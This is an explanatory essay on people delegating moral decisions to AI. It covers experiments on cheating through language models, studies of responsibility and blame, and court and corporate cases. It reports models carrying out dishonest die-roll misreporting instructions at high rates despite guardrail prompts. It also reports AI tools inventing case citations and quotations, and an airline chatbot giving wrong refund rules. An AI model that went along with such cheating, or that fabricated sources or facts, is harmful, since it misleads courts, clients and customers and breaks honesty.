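A company that offers a language model to its staff or customers can add instructions to restrain it, commonly called guardrails. Köbis and colleagues tested three: a general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity, a reminder that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and a prohibition, "You are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances." They put each message either in the system prompt, which holds the company's standing instructions to the model, or at the end of the user's text.

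The messages generally reduced cheating but usually did not eliminate it. The prohibition worked best in both tasks when it came at the end of the user's text. In the tax task, the specific reminder made no clear difference when it was in the system prompt. Köbis and colleagues find this discouraging, because a company can write one general warning for every use of a model but cannot foresee every kind of cheating it might need to prohibit. This is less of a problem for a firm that uses a model for a single purpose and knows how people cheat at it, as a firm processing expense claims might.

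The experiments also covered GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. Without a warning, Llama carried out 79 per cent of the fully dishonest dice instructions and the other two carried out 98 per cent. All four models date from 2023 or 2024, and developers have since replaced them with much more capable ones. The percentages therefore aren't reliable estimates for current models, which may refuse more often. But greater capability doesn't guarantee more refusals. GPT-4, the oldest of the four, mostly refused to cheat after any of the warnings, while the newer models were harder to restrain.

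Köbis and colleagues also argue that machines will increase the total amount of cheating simply by making delegation more common, though they note that machines may leave more evidence behind. The size of the increase depends on how often people actually let a machine decide. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) concludes that nobody knows this yet. Most of the studies it reviews measure whether people consult AI systems or say they would, and very few observe whether people act on the answer without weighing it.

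### Whether people delegate to feel less responsible

People who cheat more through a machine may not have chosen it for that purpose. In the second dice study, Köbis and colleagues expected more people to choose the machine when it came with examples or a dial, which hide dishonest intent better than rules do. About half chose it whether it came with rules, examples or a dial, so there is no sign that people sought out a way to hide their cheating, although they took advantage of one when they had it. The researchers also asked participants about their moral emotions and found no clear pattern, so the best evidence that people behave worse when they use a machine does not show that they feel less guilty.

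In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) had 800 people, mostly students in Karlsruhe, choose between donating $5 for a mosquito net that would protect one child from malaria and donating $7 for vitamin A supplements for seven children. The donations were real, and participants had nothing to gain from either, which removed the temptation to cheat and made their motives easier to study. Before choosing, they could hand the decision to a delegate, but then they would never learn the result. Half could delegate to another participant and half to "an artificial intelligence", with no further description.

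Seventeen per cent delegated to the AI, compared with 6.75 per cent who delegated to a person. In a second study with several thousand Germans and Americans, the figures were 27.8 and 18.3 per cent. People who delegated also reported feeling less responsible than people who didn't, by about three-quarters of a point on a five-point scale, and the gap was about a quarter of a point wider with the AI. But people who feel little responsibility to begin with may be more willing to delegate, so the ratings don't show that delegating made anyone feel less responsible.

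Judging by the reasons people gave in the first study, the AI was more popular than the human delegate mainly because people expected it to decide better, not because they wanted to hand over responsibility. About 7.5 per cent of those who could use the AI delegated because they thought it would decide better, while almost nobody who could delegate to a person did so for that reason. Of those who delegated to a person, 44 per cent wrote that they wanted to hand over responsibility, compared with 19 per cent of those who delegated to the AI. Because more people used the AI, both figures amount to about 3 per cent of those offered each option.

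Hüholt and Szech suspect that this belief is partly an excuse. In the second study, they told some participants that the donation was hypothetical and others that it might really be paid.

| | Hypothetical donation | Real donation |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated to the AI | 25.9% | 29.7% |
| Delegated to a person | 20.7% | 15.9% |
| Rating of AI's ability, when the AI was the delegate (1 to 5) | 2.63 | 2.81 |
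| Rating of AI's ability, when a person was the delegate (1 to 5) | 2.47 | 2.47 |

When the decision was real, people who could delegate to the AI thought more highly of its ability to make such decisions, but people who could only delegate to another person did not. Hüholt and Szech infer that the first group convinced themselves that the AI was capable because it gave them a respectable way to avoid a hard choice.

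That is plausible, but the difference is less than a fifth of a point. People who have just considered letting an AI make a real decision may also have thought of honest reasons for doing so, while those with a human delegate had no reason to think about AI. It also matters that the alternative to the AI was a random stranger with no obvious qualification for choosing between charities.

In Tontrup and Sprigman's *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, each participant had $10 of their own money to divide with a recipient and could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by giving the recipient a payment code. Involving ChatGPT made the experiment take much longer, but about 35 per cent of participants did so, and they gave significantly less than the others. Participants who thought the AI bore more responsibility were also more likely to involve it.

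Participants with generous dispositions were significantly more likely than selfish ones to choose the AI, which makes sense if they had more guilt to avoid. This is the best evidence here that some people use an AI system to avoid feeling guilty. The experiment compared ChatGPT with an ordinary computer program and had no human delegate, so it doesn't show that they would rather use an AI than a person.

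### The experiment that found no difference

Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018), in *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, had looked for such an effect and reported none. Participants in Jena, Germany, chose between two ways of dividing money. The selfish division gave each decision-maker 12 euros and the recipient 2, and the fair one gave everybody 10. Some people decided alone. Others decided jointly with a second person or a computer, and the selfish division went ahead only if both had chosen it. Everyone rated, from 0 to 100, how responsible they felt for the outcome and how guilty they would feel about the selfish division.

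People who decided with a computer felt about 2 points less responsible than people who decided with a human partner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two groups also felt about equally guilty. People who decided alone felt 14 points more responsible than people with a human partner.

So "no effect" here means that a computer partner was no different from a human one, not that people felt as responsible as if they had acted alone. The two differences together imply that people who decided alone felt about 16 points more responsible than people with a computer partner. Kirchkamp and Strobel did not test that comparison directly, but it suggests that a computer can reduce a sense of responsibility about as much as a person can. Sharing the decision did not clearly reduce guilt, however, whether the partner was a human or a computer.

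The experiments also differ in several ways that could account for their results:

| | Hüholt and Szech | Tontrup and Sprigman | Kirchkamp and Strobel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did people choose to involve the machine? | Yes | Yes | No |
| What was it compared with? | A human delegate | An ordinary program | A human partner, or deciding alone |
| What did it do? | Made the whole decision | Carried out the transfer | Made one of two choices |
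| Did the person gain from being selfish? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Main result | More people delegated to the AI | People who involved it gave less | Similar responsibility and guilt with either partner |

The most important difference is probably what participants knew about the machine. Kirchkamp and Strobel told theirs that the computer chose the selfish option as often as people had in earlier sessions, so they had no good reason to think it wiser than a human partner. Hüholt and Szech gave theirs no such information, so they could imagine something much better than a stranger. Their AI was actually a neural network trained on the choices of other participants, so it imitated the same people whom others were reluctant to trust.

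An experiment by Gogoll and Uhl, which Kirchkamp and Strobel describe, fits this explanation. Participants could delegate a decision affecting a third party to a person or to an algorithm that reproduced earlier human behaviour, and only about 27 per cent chose the algorithm. Repeating the Karlsruhe experiment and telling half the participants how the AI works would test the explanation directly. If the AI's advantage disappears in the informed group, people were drawn to its supposed ability.

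The date may also matter, because Kirchkamp and Strobel ran their sessions in 2016, when few people had talked to a computer that could discuss a moral problem. Their participants also had no say in whether a computer took part, so the experiment could not attract the people who most wanted to shed responsibility.

Hüholt and Szech also summarise a study by Freisinger and Schneider that comes closer to the owner's situation. Participants faced a fictional decision about layoffs, and in interviews they said they delegated to an AI mainly to relieve themselves of the burden of responsibility. This differs from what the Karlsruhe students wrote about charities, perhaps because choosing whom to dismiss is unpleasant. People's motives for using a machine may therefore depend partly on the decision they face.

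### Punishment after advice from an AI

The owner might hope that other people will be more lenient if an AI told her to do it. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) tested this with real money. Decision-makers could keep 100 points for themselves, or keep 60 and give 40 to a charity that offsets carbon emissions. Some first read advice from another person or from GPT-4 to choose either the selfish or the generous option.

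Another 633 Americans then judged these choices. They knew what kind of advice each decision-maker had received and where it came from, but did not read the advice itself. They could spend up to 20 of their own points on punishment, and each point they spent took 3 from the decision-maker. The table shows how much they spent on average to punish people who kept everything.

| Advice the selfish person had received | From a human | From an AI |
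|---|---|---|
| To be selfish | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| To be generous | 6.21 | 6.03 |
| None | 5.41 | 5.41 |

The source of the advice made no detectable difference, and the experiment was large enough that even a one-point difference is unlikely. The content of the advice had a small effect. Selfish people lost about 16 of their 100 points if they had received no advice and about 13 if they had followed selfish advice, a difference worth roughly 12 pence.

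Part of that small reduction may have been a reward for following advice. The judges also took slightly more from generous people who had ignored selfish advice than from generous people who had followed generous advice. But this difference was about three times as large for selfish behaviour, so obedience doesn't fully explain the reduction.

The judges also divided responsibility between the decision-maker and the adviser. When someone had followed selfish advice, the judges assigned 38 per cent of the responsibility to the adviser if the adviser was human and 36 per cent if it was an AI. Leib and colleagues had not planned this analysis, and a 2-point difference has little practical importance. The more striking result is that the judges assigned over a third of the responsibility to a computer program. The wording of the question may have encouraged this, because it presented responsibility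 as a fixed amount to be shared between the two.

In this experiment, the AI only gave advice. The decision-maker still chose, and the judges could not punish the AI, so their attention stayed on her. There is less evidence about owners who let software make the decision, and it is contradictory. Hüholt and Szech cite an experiment by Feier and colleagues in which people were punished less for a bad outcome if they had delegated the task to a machine rather than to a person. In Gogoll and Uhl's experiment, however, observers rewarded people less for delegating to a machine, whatever the outcome.

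### More responsibility for the machine's human teammate

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) found that people hold someone *more* responsible for a mistake if the other member of the team is an AI. In the study, 1,801 people read about a two-member team that processes bank loans. An investigation blames the team for an error, but nothing in the story indicates which member caused it. Participants then divided 100 points of responsibility between the two members, sometimes imagining themselves on the team and sometimes judging somebody else.

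| Error, and whose responsibility people judged | Human's share, with a human colleague | Human's share, with an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, their own (first study) | 41 | 48 |
| Discrimination, their own (fourth study) | 45 | 56 |
| Discrimination, another person's | 55 | 64 |
| Loans people could not afford, their own | 48 | 59 |
| Falsified customer data, another person's | 51 | about 65 |
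| Filing error, another person's | 54 | 65 |

The human's share rose by 7 to about 14 points when the colleague was an AI, and the increase was not clearly larger for serious errors than for trivial ones. Nyilasy and colleagues argue that this happens because people see an AI as bound by its design and instructions, and so assume the human had more freedom to act differently. In their second study, ratings of autonomy statistically accounted for a little under half of the effect. In the fourth, ratings of the AI's mental abilities did not explain it.

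The studies of "AI-induced human responsibility" always compare working with an AI to working with a human colleague, so the name could wrongly suggest that people are held more responsible with an AI than alone. Someone who had processed the loans alone would probably get more than 65 per cent of the responsibility. About a third of it therefore still shifts to the AI, much as it did to the AI adviser in Leib and colleagues' experiment, and somewhat more shifts to a human colleague.

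People judged themselves more leniently than they judged others, but no more so when their teammate was an AI than when it was a human. In the fourth study, they assigned themselves about 8 points less than they assigned another person in the same position when the teammate was an AI, and about 10 points less when it was a human. Hüholt and Szech's result differs from that of Dong and Bocian, who found that people attribute more responsibility to an AI for their own wrongdoing than for other people's.

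Participants were reacting to short stories about one industry, and they faced no consequences for judging harshly. Nyilasy and colleagues also did not register their predictions in advance, although four studies with the same result make a fluke unlikely. If autonomy is the explanation, the extra responsibility should shrink when an AI agent has wide powers and the person working with it can only approve what it proposes. If it doesn't shrink, the person may take the blame for a system they barely controlled, a position some writers call a moral crumple zone.

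### How well the three claims hold up

There is strong evidence that people behave worse when they act through a machine than when they act in person. Dishonesty increased both when people had to use a machine and when they chose to, and it increased most when they could leave the dishonest part unsaid. There is much less evidence that people ask a machine for worse things than they would ask a human delegate. Whether a machine is more willing than a person to carry out a dishonest request depends on the model, and the figures for GPT-4 are now old.

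The evidence that people use machines to feel less responsible is suggestive at best. Some people probably do, especially when their own money is involved or the decision is unpleasant. But many may sincerely think the machine will decide better, and a person who wants to avoid a decision has a motive to believe that. Telling people exactly how the system works would make it harder for them to believe this without good grounds.

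The claim that observers are more forgiving when the scapegoat is a machine has the weakest support. Observers seem to treat an AI adviser much like a human one, and to give an AI teammate less responsibility than a human teammate. None of these experiments repeats Bartling and Fischbacher's game with an AI as the delegate. Doing so would show whether an AI protects a principal as well as a person does, or only as well as a die does.

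Looking at the instructions people give AI systems is more useful to a firm than guessing at their motives. Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding systems that let people claim they didn't know how the machine would interpret their instructions. The firm's owner could require anyone who sets a goal for an AI agent to write down what the agent must not do to reach it. A manager who wants lower absence costs would then have to state whether dismissing people for being ill is acceptable, and most would find that much harder than leaving the decision to the software.

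## Duties that remain with the person or firm that uses AI

An owner who gives an AI agent written limits is still responsible for the result if the agent breaks them. A duty is non-delegable when it stays with its holder even when someone or something else does the work. Sometimes the holder may delegate all the work but remains liable if it goes wrong. In many legal systems, for example, a firm that hires a contractor to make its machinery safe is liable to an injured employee if the contractor was careless. Other times the holder must do part of the work personally, as when courts require lawyers to read the cases they cite.

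The argument for leaving the duty with the person who signs a document has three premises. Other people rely on the signature. The signer can check the document more easily than they can. Without the duty, the signer would have little reason to check, because much of the harm from a mistake falls on the people who rely on the signature.

Court filings are a good place to test this argument, because a judge who finds an invented case can order the lawyer to explain how it got there. Illinois Courts, the state judiciary's website, traces the problem to *Mata v. Avianca* (2023). In that case, two lawyers cited cases in a filing that ChatGPT had made up and then stood by them, as ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K* reports. A federal judge in New York ordered the lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 for doing so.

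### Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue

In December 2024, the toy company Flycatcher sued many businesses and individuals for trademark infringement, among other things. On 20 June 2025, Steven Feldman, the lawyer for one defendant, Affable Avenue, asked the court to dismiss the claims against his client. Judge Katherine Failla describes what followed in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC* (2026).

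Within two days, Joel MacMull, who represented another defendant, noticed that at least thirteen of the cases in Feldman's brief did not exist. Eight others were real but did not contain the words Feldman had quoted from them. MacMull sent him a list and asked him to withdraw the brief. Feldman replied that he could not verify some citations because he had given up an expensive research subscription, and he asked MacMull to check the corrected draft for him. MacMull refused and told the judge.

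Failla ordered Feldman to explain himself. He responded with a letter about scribes in the ancient libraries of Ashurbanipal. She concluded that he had written it with AI. The letter attributed a quotation to the *Mata* decision that came from an article about *Mata*. In August, while waiting for a hearing on his conduct, he submitted another brief that cited a nonexistent case. The real case he had meant to cite appeared in several earlier filings, including one of his own.

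At the hearing, Failla told Feldman that a quarter of the cases in his first brief were invented. He corrected her, saying it was 14 out of 60. He said he had found cases through Google, then put the brief through three rounds of review by AI programs, and he admitted that he had not fully checked the citations himself. He thought the errors had been introduced during the AI review. Failla didn't find this credible. She concluded that AI had invented the cases when Feldman was preparing the brief and that he had never properly checked them.

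On 5 February 2026, Failla struck out Affable's filings and entered default judgment against it, so Affable lost without any ruling on whether Flycatcher's claims were justified. In October, she ordered Feldman to pay MacMull $38,877.59, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026). MacMull had asked for $43,086.59, but Failla reduced his fees by a tenth, mainly because Feldman worked alone and had limited means. MacMull's original claim covered about 73 hours of work at $575 an hour, including time spent claiming the money.

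Affable, the client, had the most to lose from the invented cases its lawyer, Feldman, cited, but the least chance of preventing them. Judge Failla relied on a 1962 Supreme Court decision that holds people to what their lawyers do. Without that rule, the other side might suffer for the mistakes of a lawyer it did not choose. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) suggests that Affable could now sue Feldman for malpractice, but this may not help much if he has little money and no insurance. A client usually can't recognise an invented case any more than a patient can recognise a wrong diagnosis. Punishing clients may make them choose lawyers more carefully, but it won't enable them to check their lawyers' work.

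### Why three rounds of AI review did not count

Failla did not object to lawyers using AI for research and writing. But she would have found that Feldman broke the rules even if she had believed everything he said about his method, because he had not read the cases he cited. Under Rule 11 of the federal rules for civil cases, a lawyer who files a document certifies that he has made a reasonable inquiry and believes its legal arguments have a basis in existing law, or in a serious argument for changing it. The federal appeals court for New York held in *Park v. Kim* (2024) that the rule requires lawyers, at the very least, to read the cases they cite. Even if three AI programs had reported no problem, Feldman would not have learned from their reports what the cases said.

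The reports were also poor evidence that the cases existed. Verifying a delegate's output means checking it against a source independent of the delegate, in this case published court decisions. Feldman told MacMull that his tools did not verify citations to Westlaw, a commercial database of cases.

Asking a language model to correct its own mistakes can also leave a lawyer with new ones. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana lawyer who wrote a brief with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. A law clerk caught fabricated quotations in the first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to fix them, then filed the new draft without reviewing it or having the quotations checked again. Judge Jerry Edwards found seven quotations in it that were invented or misrepresented.

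Automated checks can be useful if they consult the right source. In *Dec v. Mullin*, a March 2026 Seventh Circuit opinion reprinted by FindLaw, the federal appeals court in Chicago reminded lawyers that checking citations is "easier now than ever" because they can submit a whole brief to Westlaw or its competitor LexisNexis. That would probably have exposed all 14 of Feldman's invented citations, but it would not have shown whether the real cases supported his arguments. A language model with the full text of each case could help check that, and might notice things a tired lawyer would miss.

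If such programs become more reliable than lawyers, accuracy alone will be a weaker reason to require lawyers to read the cases they cite. But a lawyer who has read the cases can also answer for the brief. If a judge asks why a case supports an argument, that lawyer can give an answer and defend it. At the hearing, Feldman repeatedly failed to answer Failla's questions about his own filings.

### Whether the argument for the duty holds

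The first premise, that others rely on the signer, has good support. In *Whiting v. City of Athens* (Bush, 2026), which involved lawsuits over a city fireworks show, two lawyers filed briefs with more than two dozen fake citations and false statements of fact. The judges of the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court that covers Tennessee, could no longer trust the briefs, so they had to verify every citation. Courts don't always realize they need to check. ABA Journal describes a California dispute over shared custody of a dog in which both the opposing lawyer and the trial court missed the hallucinations.

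The second premise, that the signer can check with the least effort, is right about some checks and doubtful about others. The signer chose the cited case and knows what he is using it to show, so he is well placed to judge whether it does. His check also saves other people from repeating it. If a brief has 60 citations and each takes five minutes to look up, the signer needs five hours. If he doesn't check them, the opposing lawyer and the judge's clerk may each spend five hours doing so, and the total could be far higher in a lawsuit with twenty defendants.

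But a court could check whether the cases exist just as easily, by running every brief through an automated check on arrival. The signer would then mainly need to make sure that the real cases support his arguments. The difficulty of checking is also a better excuse for people who represent themselves, who may have neither training nor access to a legal database. Feldman had less of an excuse, because he could have used Westlaw or LexisNexis at a bar association library, though he said he didn't have time to go.

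As for the third premise, lawyers would have some reason to check even without a legal duty, because citing an invented case can embarrass them and weaken their client's position. But they may still win without checking. In Louisiana, Edwards granted part of the motion despite the seven bad quotations. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who collects such cases, told the news agency AFP that some lawyers still win because they were right on the merits. In *Dec v. Mullin*, the false citations mainly supported a point that nobody disputed, so they could hardly have changed the outcome. A lawyer who thinks only about winning may therefore check too little.

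### How far the duty reaches

Bush wrote that no court filing should contain a citation, from AI or any other source, that a lawyer has not personally "read and verified", quoting the California case *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025). Bush's court fined each of the two lawyers $15,000 and ordered them to pay the other side's legal fees and double its costs. It did not punish their client because it had no evidence that he took part. These penalties fit the argument for the duty better than the default judgment against Affable does, because they penalized the people who could have checked the citations.

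Under this standard, no one has to prove that a lawyer used AI. The two lawyers in *Whiting* refused to tell the court whether they had used it or how they had checked their citations. In *Dec v. Mullin*, the lawyer denied using AI and said she had presumably copied the passage from an older brief. The judges found her denial plausible but still publicly admonished her.

American courts commonly require lawyers from other states to work with a local one. In January 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania (2026) considered a memorandum that a newly hired lawyer in New York had helped prepare using AI. The senior lawyer on the case asked her local colleague to sign and file it, and neither of them checked the citations. The court found both of them at fault. Firing the new lawyer did not relieve the senior lawyer of her own duty.

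Four lawyers in a Kansas case paid a total of $12,000, according to Straight Arrow News' *Is it real or is it AI?*. One had used ChatGPT to help write the documents. Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief* reports that two others had not read them before filing. The fourth, the local lawyer, had read them but did not check the citations, even though he had found a citation error in an earlier brief. In a Delaware case, the judge found three lawyers in breach of the rules but sanctioned only two, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The judge did not sanction the local lawyer, who said he had received the filing at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors.

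It seems fair for a lawyer's punishment to depend on how much chance he had to check a brief, as long as his duty to check it stays the same. A local lawyer who receives a brief an hour before the deadline can refuse to sign it, but the client might then lose the case. But if courts always excused him, the lawyers who write the briefs would have a reason to send them late.

Courts have also begun to criticise lawyers who fail to spot an opponent's fake citations. In *Dec v. Mullin*, the judges wrote that the opposing lawyers' failure gave them "pause, albeit to a lesser degree". In *Noland*, the court refused to award legal fees to the other side, which had not noticed the fabrications, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2025). MacMull, by contrast, was paid for finding fake citations. Rewarding lawyers who catch them is probably better than giving lawyers a full duty to look.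 Lawyers already have a motive to find fault with an opponent's brief, and if they had to check its citations, the opponent would have even less reason to check them himself. Feldman tried to rely on his opponent in a similar way when he asked MacMull to check his draft.

Judges have made the same mistake. In 2025, two federal judges, Henry Wingate in Mississippi and Julien Neals in New Jersey, issued rulings with AI errors that nobody had caught. Both withdrew their rulings and acknowledged that their staff had used AI, according to Illinois Courts. People rely on a ruling even more than on a brief, since it binds the parties and other lawyers may cite it. The argument for a duty to check is therefore especially strong for judges, but they face no ready equivalent of the fines they impose on lawyers. The parties can ask a judge to correct a ruling or can appeal. Both judges were experienced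 and had staff and access to the main legal databases, so the cost of subscriptions cannot explain every failure to check.

### What a count of cases can show

By June 2026, Charlotin's database contained 1,600 examples from 35 countries, including 1,116 from the United States, 173 from Canada, 74 from Australia and 59 from Britain. It covers lawyers and people who represent themselves, and includes misquoted and outdated law as well as invented cases.

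The database is incomplete because members of the public help to compile it. It also can't be used to calculate what share of lawyers make such errors or what share of filings contain them, since nobody knows how many people used AI without a mistake or made a mistake that no one noticed. American cases make up 70 per cent of the total, but that could partly reflect the number of lawsuits in the United States, or how closely people there look for errors. ChatGPT appears often, as one would expect of a popular chatbot even if it made errors no more often than its rivals.

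Comparing different lists is risky too. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100 cases in October 2026, but it includes suspected cases as well as confirmed ones, so the difference from Charlotin's 59 in June doesn't show that British cases nearly doubled in four months.

Sanctions may be having some effect even if the total keeps rising. If lawyers used AI ten times as often and filed five times as many hallucinations, the error rate would have halved. Still, courts have not stopped lawyers from filing them. Bush justified the $15,000 fines by saying that smaller ones had "plainly been inadequate", given the steady stream of new cases.

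### Why sanctions have not stopped it

One explanation is that skipping the check often pays. Suppose a lawyer could save five hours by not checking a brief and bill them to another client at $575 an hour, earning $2,875. If one unchecked brief in ten led to a fine, the fine would have to be $28,750 to cancel out that gain. In Louisiana, Edwards imposed a $1,000 fine and a three-hour course on using AI. These odds are invented, and a lawyer also risks his reputation, his client and a bill for the other side's fees. Still, if one unchecked brief in two led to a fine, $5,750 would be enough, so finding more of the errors may work better than increasing the fines. Paying opponents to report fake citations, as Failla did, should improve the odds of detection.

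Some lawyers don't seem to change their behaviour even after a court has caught them. Feldman filed another invented case while facing sanctions for the earlier ones. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a New York appeal, *LeTennier*, in which a lawyer also repeated the errors instead of showing contrition, and had to pay $5,000 for them. Rajan, a lawyer of nearly 40 years' practice, could give no valid reason for failing to verify his citations. He asked the court to limit his penalty to $950 because he had already paid more than $73,000 in sanctions, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026).

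Other lawyers had no record of misconduct. One, named Howe, told the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit that he had never been disciplined in his 40-year career. He admitted that his briefs contained three AI-invented quotations and that he had not adequately reviewed the draft. Someone who believes a draft is accurate has no reason to think a fine applies to him, however large. Charlotin's data also suggest that lack of time makes the problem worse, but people follow machine advice without checking it even when a check would take seconds.

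Larger fines are therefore most useful against lawyers who know the risk and take it. For lawyers who don't expect an error, an automatic check when they file would probably help more. If the court's system rejected a brief because it could not find 14 of its 60 cases, even a lawyer who trusted the AI would have to look at those 14, though someone would still need to read the other 46 to confirm that they support the brief.

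### When the law lets people rely on others

Company directors have much more freedom to rely on others than lawyers have when they sign a brief. Section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law, which governs many large American companies, fully protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records and on reports from its officers and employees. Directors can also rely on an outside adviser if they reasonably believe the subject is within the adviser's professional or expert competence, and if the company chose the adviser with reasonable care.

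The legal protection for directors who rely on experts follows much the same reasoning as Hardwig's argument for deferring to experts. A board that approves a merger, a pension scheme and a new factory in one afternoon cannot redo the work of the bankers, actuaries and engineers, so the directors have to choose advisers carefully instead. In *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), a case about a large payment to a departing president of Disney, Delaware's Supreme Court listed ways to overcome this protection. A shareholder might show, for example, that the directors did not rely on the expert, or that they overlooked something so obvious that they were grossly negligent whatever the expert said.

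Company directors may have to check accounts themselves even when specialists have prepared them. In 2007, the accounts of the Australian shopping-centre group Centro listed about A$1.5 billion of debt as long-term when it was due within a year. Centro's finance staff and its auditor, PricewaterhouseCoopers, missed the error. In *ASIC v Healey* (2011), brought by Australia's corporate regulator, the Federal Court found that seven directors had breached their duties by approving the accounts. The directors could have others prepare the accounts, but they had to read and understand the accounts themselves and compare them with what they already knew about the company's debts.

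The directors argued that their board papers were very long and complicated. Middleton replied that a board can control how much information it receives. At the penalty stage, he declared that the six non-executive directors had broken the law but did not fine or ban them. Like the Delaware judge who spared the local lawyer, he treated the duty as theirs even though he thought they deserved little punishment for failing in it.

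The Australian decision doesn't bind Delaware's courts, but the two approaches can be reconciled. Directors can accept an engineer's opinion on whether a bridge is sound, because they are not equipped to check it and the engineer has examined the design. The Centro directors had to approve the document that misclassified the debt, and they already knew enough to notice the error by reading it. A lawyer who cites a case is closer to the Centro directors than to a board consulting an engineer, because he has the training to read the case. His client also relies on him as the expert, so nobody will have read the case if he relies on someone else who hasn't.

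### Whether an AI system could be the expert

Suppose the owner's company has a board that asks an AI system whether closing a depot would be lawful. The most obvious obstacle to protection under section 141(e) is that the law refers to an expert as a "person". Delaware's courts do not appear to have decided whether an AI system could qualify, but a ruling that it does would be surprising because no legal system treats an AI system as a legal person.

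The board may be able to rely on AI indirectly. If the company's legal director uses it to prepare a report, reviews the report and presents it as her own, the directors are relying on an employee. They would have more trouble showing good faith if they knew that she passed on AI answers without reading them. Saving an AI answer in the company's files might make it a company record, but a court would probably be reluctant to protect directors who relied on doubtful advice just because it had been saved.

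There is a reasonable case for changing the law. A company can test an AI system on hundreds of past questions with known answers, which it cannot do with a human adviser before hiring one. If the system gave better answers than the available experts, a rule that protected only those who consulted people would encourage boards to pay for worse advice to avoid blame.

However, a test on old questions may not show how the system will handle a new one, and the developer may change the system after the test. Unlike a careless lawyer, an AI developer may also owe the company very little for bad advice, so protecting directors who relied on its system could leave shareholders with almost the whole loss. A legislature could make the protection depend largely on the care people had taken, by requiring the company to test the system on similar questions, record the version it used and name a person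 who reviewed the answer.

### Air Canada's chatbot

A firm can also be liable when its AI system gives wrong information to someone else. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. It also gave him a link to another page on the website, which correctly stated that the airline did not allow applications after travel. Air Canada refused his claim.

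In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, ordered the airline to pay Moffatt C$812.02, including interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held that Air Canada was responsible for all the information on its website, including the chatbot's answers, and that Moffatt had no reason to think one part of the site was more reliable than another.

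All three premises fit this case well. Customers rely on what an airline tells them about its fares. The airline knows its own rules, so it can check the chatbot's answers much more easily than thousands of customers can. If the airline could deny responsibility for wrong answers, it would keep the savings from using a chatbot while customers paid for its mistakes.

Moffatt won because the tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate, so the decision doesn't make firms liable for every error. It also doesn't bind other courts. Air Canada gave no information about the kind of software it used, so the case gives little guidance on how much testing would have been enough. An airline that had regularly tested its chatbot on fare questions and corrected the errors would have had a better defence. The owner would also have to show reasonable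 care if she set up a chatbot to tell her drivers how to report sick leave and it gave one of them the wrong deadline.

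## Human reviewers without real control, and harms nobody answers for

A firm that wants to show it took reasonable care with an AI system will often appoint someone to approve what the system produces. This reviewer protects the people the system affects only if she can find and correct its mistakes. Otherwise, she is mainly useful to the firm as someone to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this position after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person nearest to an automated system takes the blame when it fails, even if she had little control over what it did, and this protects the technology's reputation.

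### The safety driver in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona, with her bicycle. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if the software failed. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash but failed to identify her or predict that she was heading into the car's path. The car was a Volvo whose built-in emergency braking would probably have stopped it in time, but Uber's set-up disabled this feature whenever Uber's software was driving.

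Within days, Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Prosecutors later charged Vasquez with negligent homicide and declined to charge Uber. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023).

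Vasquez probably deserved some of the blame. The authorities said she had been streaming a television show on a phone and looking down. Her lawyers said the show was playing on a different phone and she was reading work messages. Federal investigators named her failure to watch the road as the main cause of the crash, but they also blamed Uber's inadequate safety procedures, its poor oversight of its drivers and Arizona's weak supervision of the tests. Uber had replaced an automatic brake with the kind of monitoring job that, as Bainbridge warned, people do badly. Elish's idea still fits the case, because Vasquez received all of the criminal punishment even though investigators also faulted Uber and Arizona.

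Elish doesn't think every failure produces a moral crumple zone. In the 1980s, a software error in the Therac-25 radiation machine led technicians to give patients massive overdoses, because the screen showed that the machine had not delivered the dose. The technicians' only sign of the overdoses was that some patients felt pain. By the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first, investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Operators are more likely to be blamed right after a widely reported accident, when their actions are visible and nobody has yet examined the design.

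### Why requiring a human can make things worse

Legislators often respond to worries about automated decisions by requiring a person to oversee them. Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and found two flaws. The evidence suggests that people cannot oversee the algorithms as the policies expect, and the policies therefore legitimise faulty systems without fixing them. An agency can tell critics that an official makes the final decision, the company that sold the system can claim that the system only gives advice, and the official takes the blame when something goes wrong.

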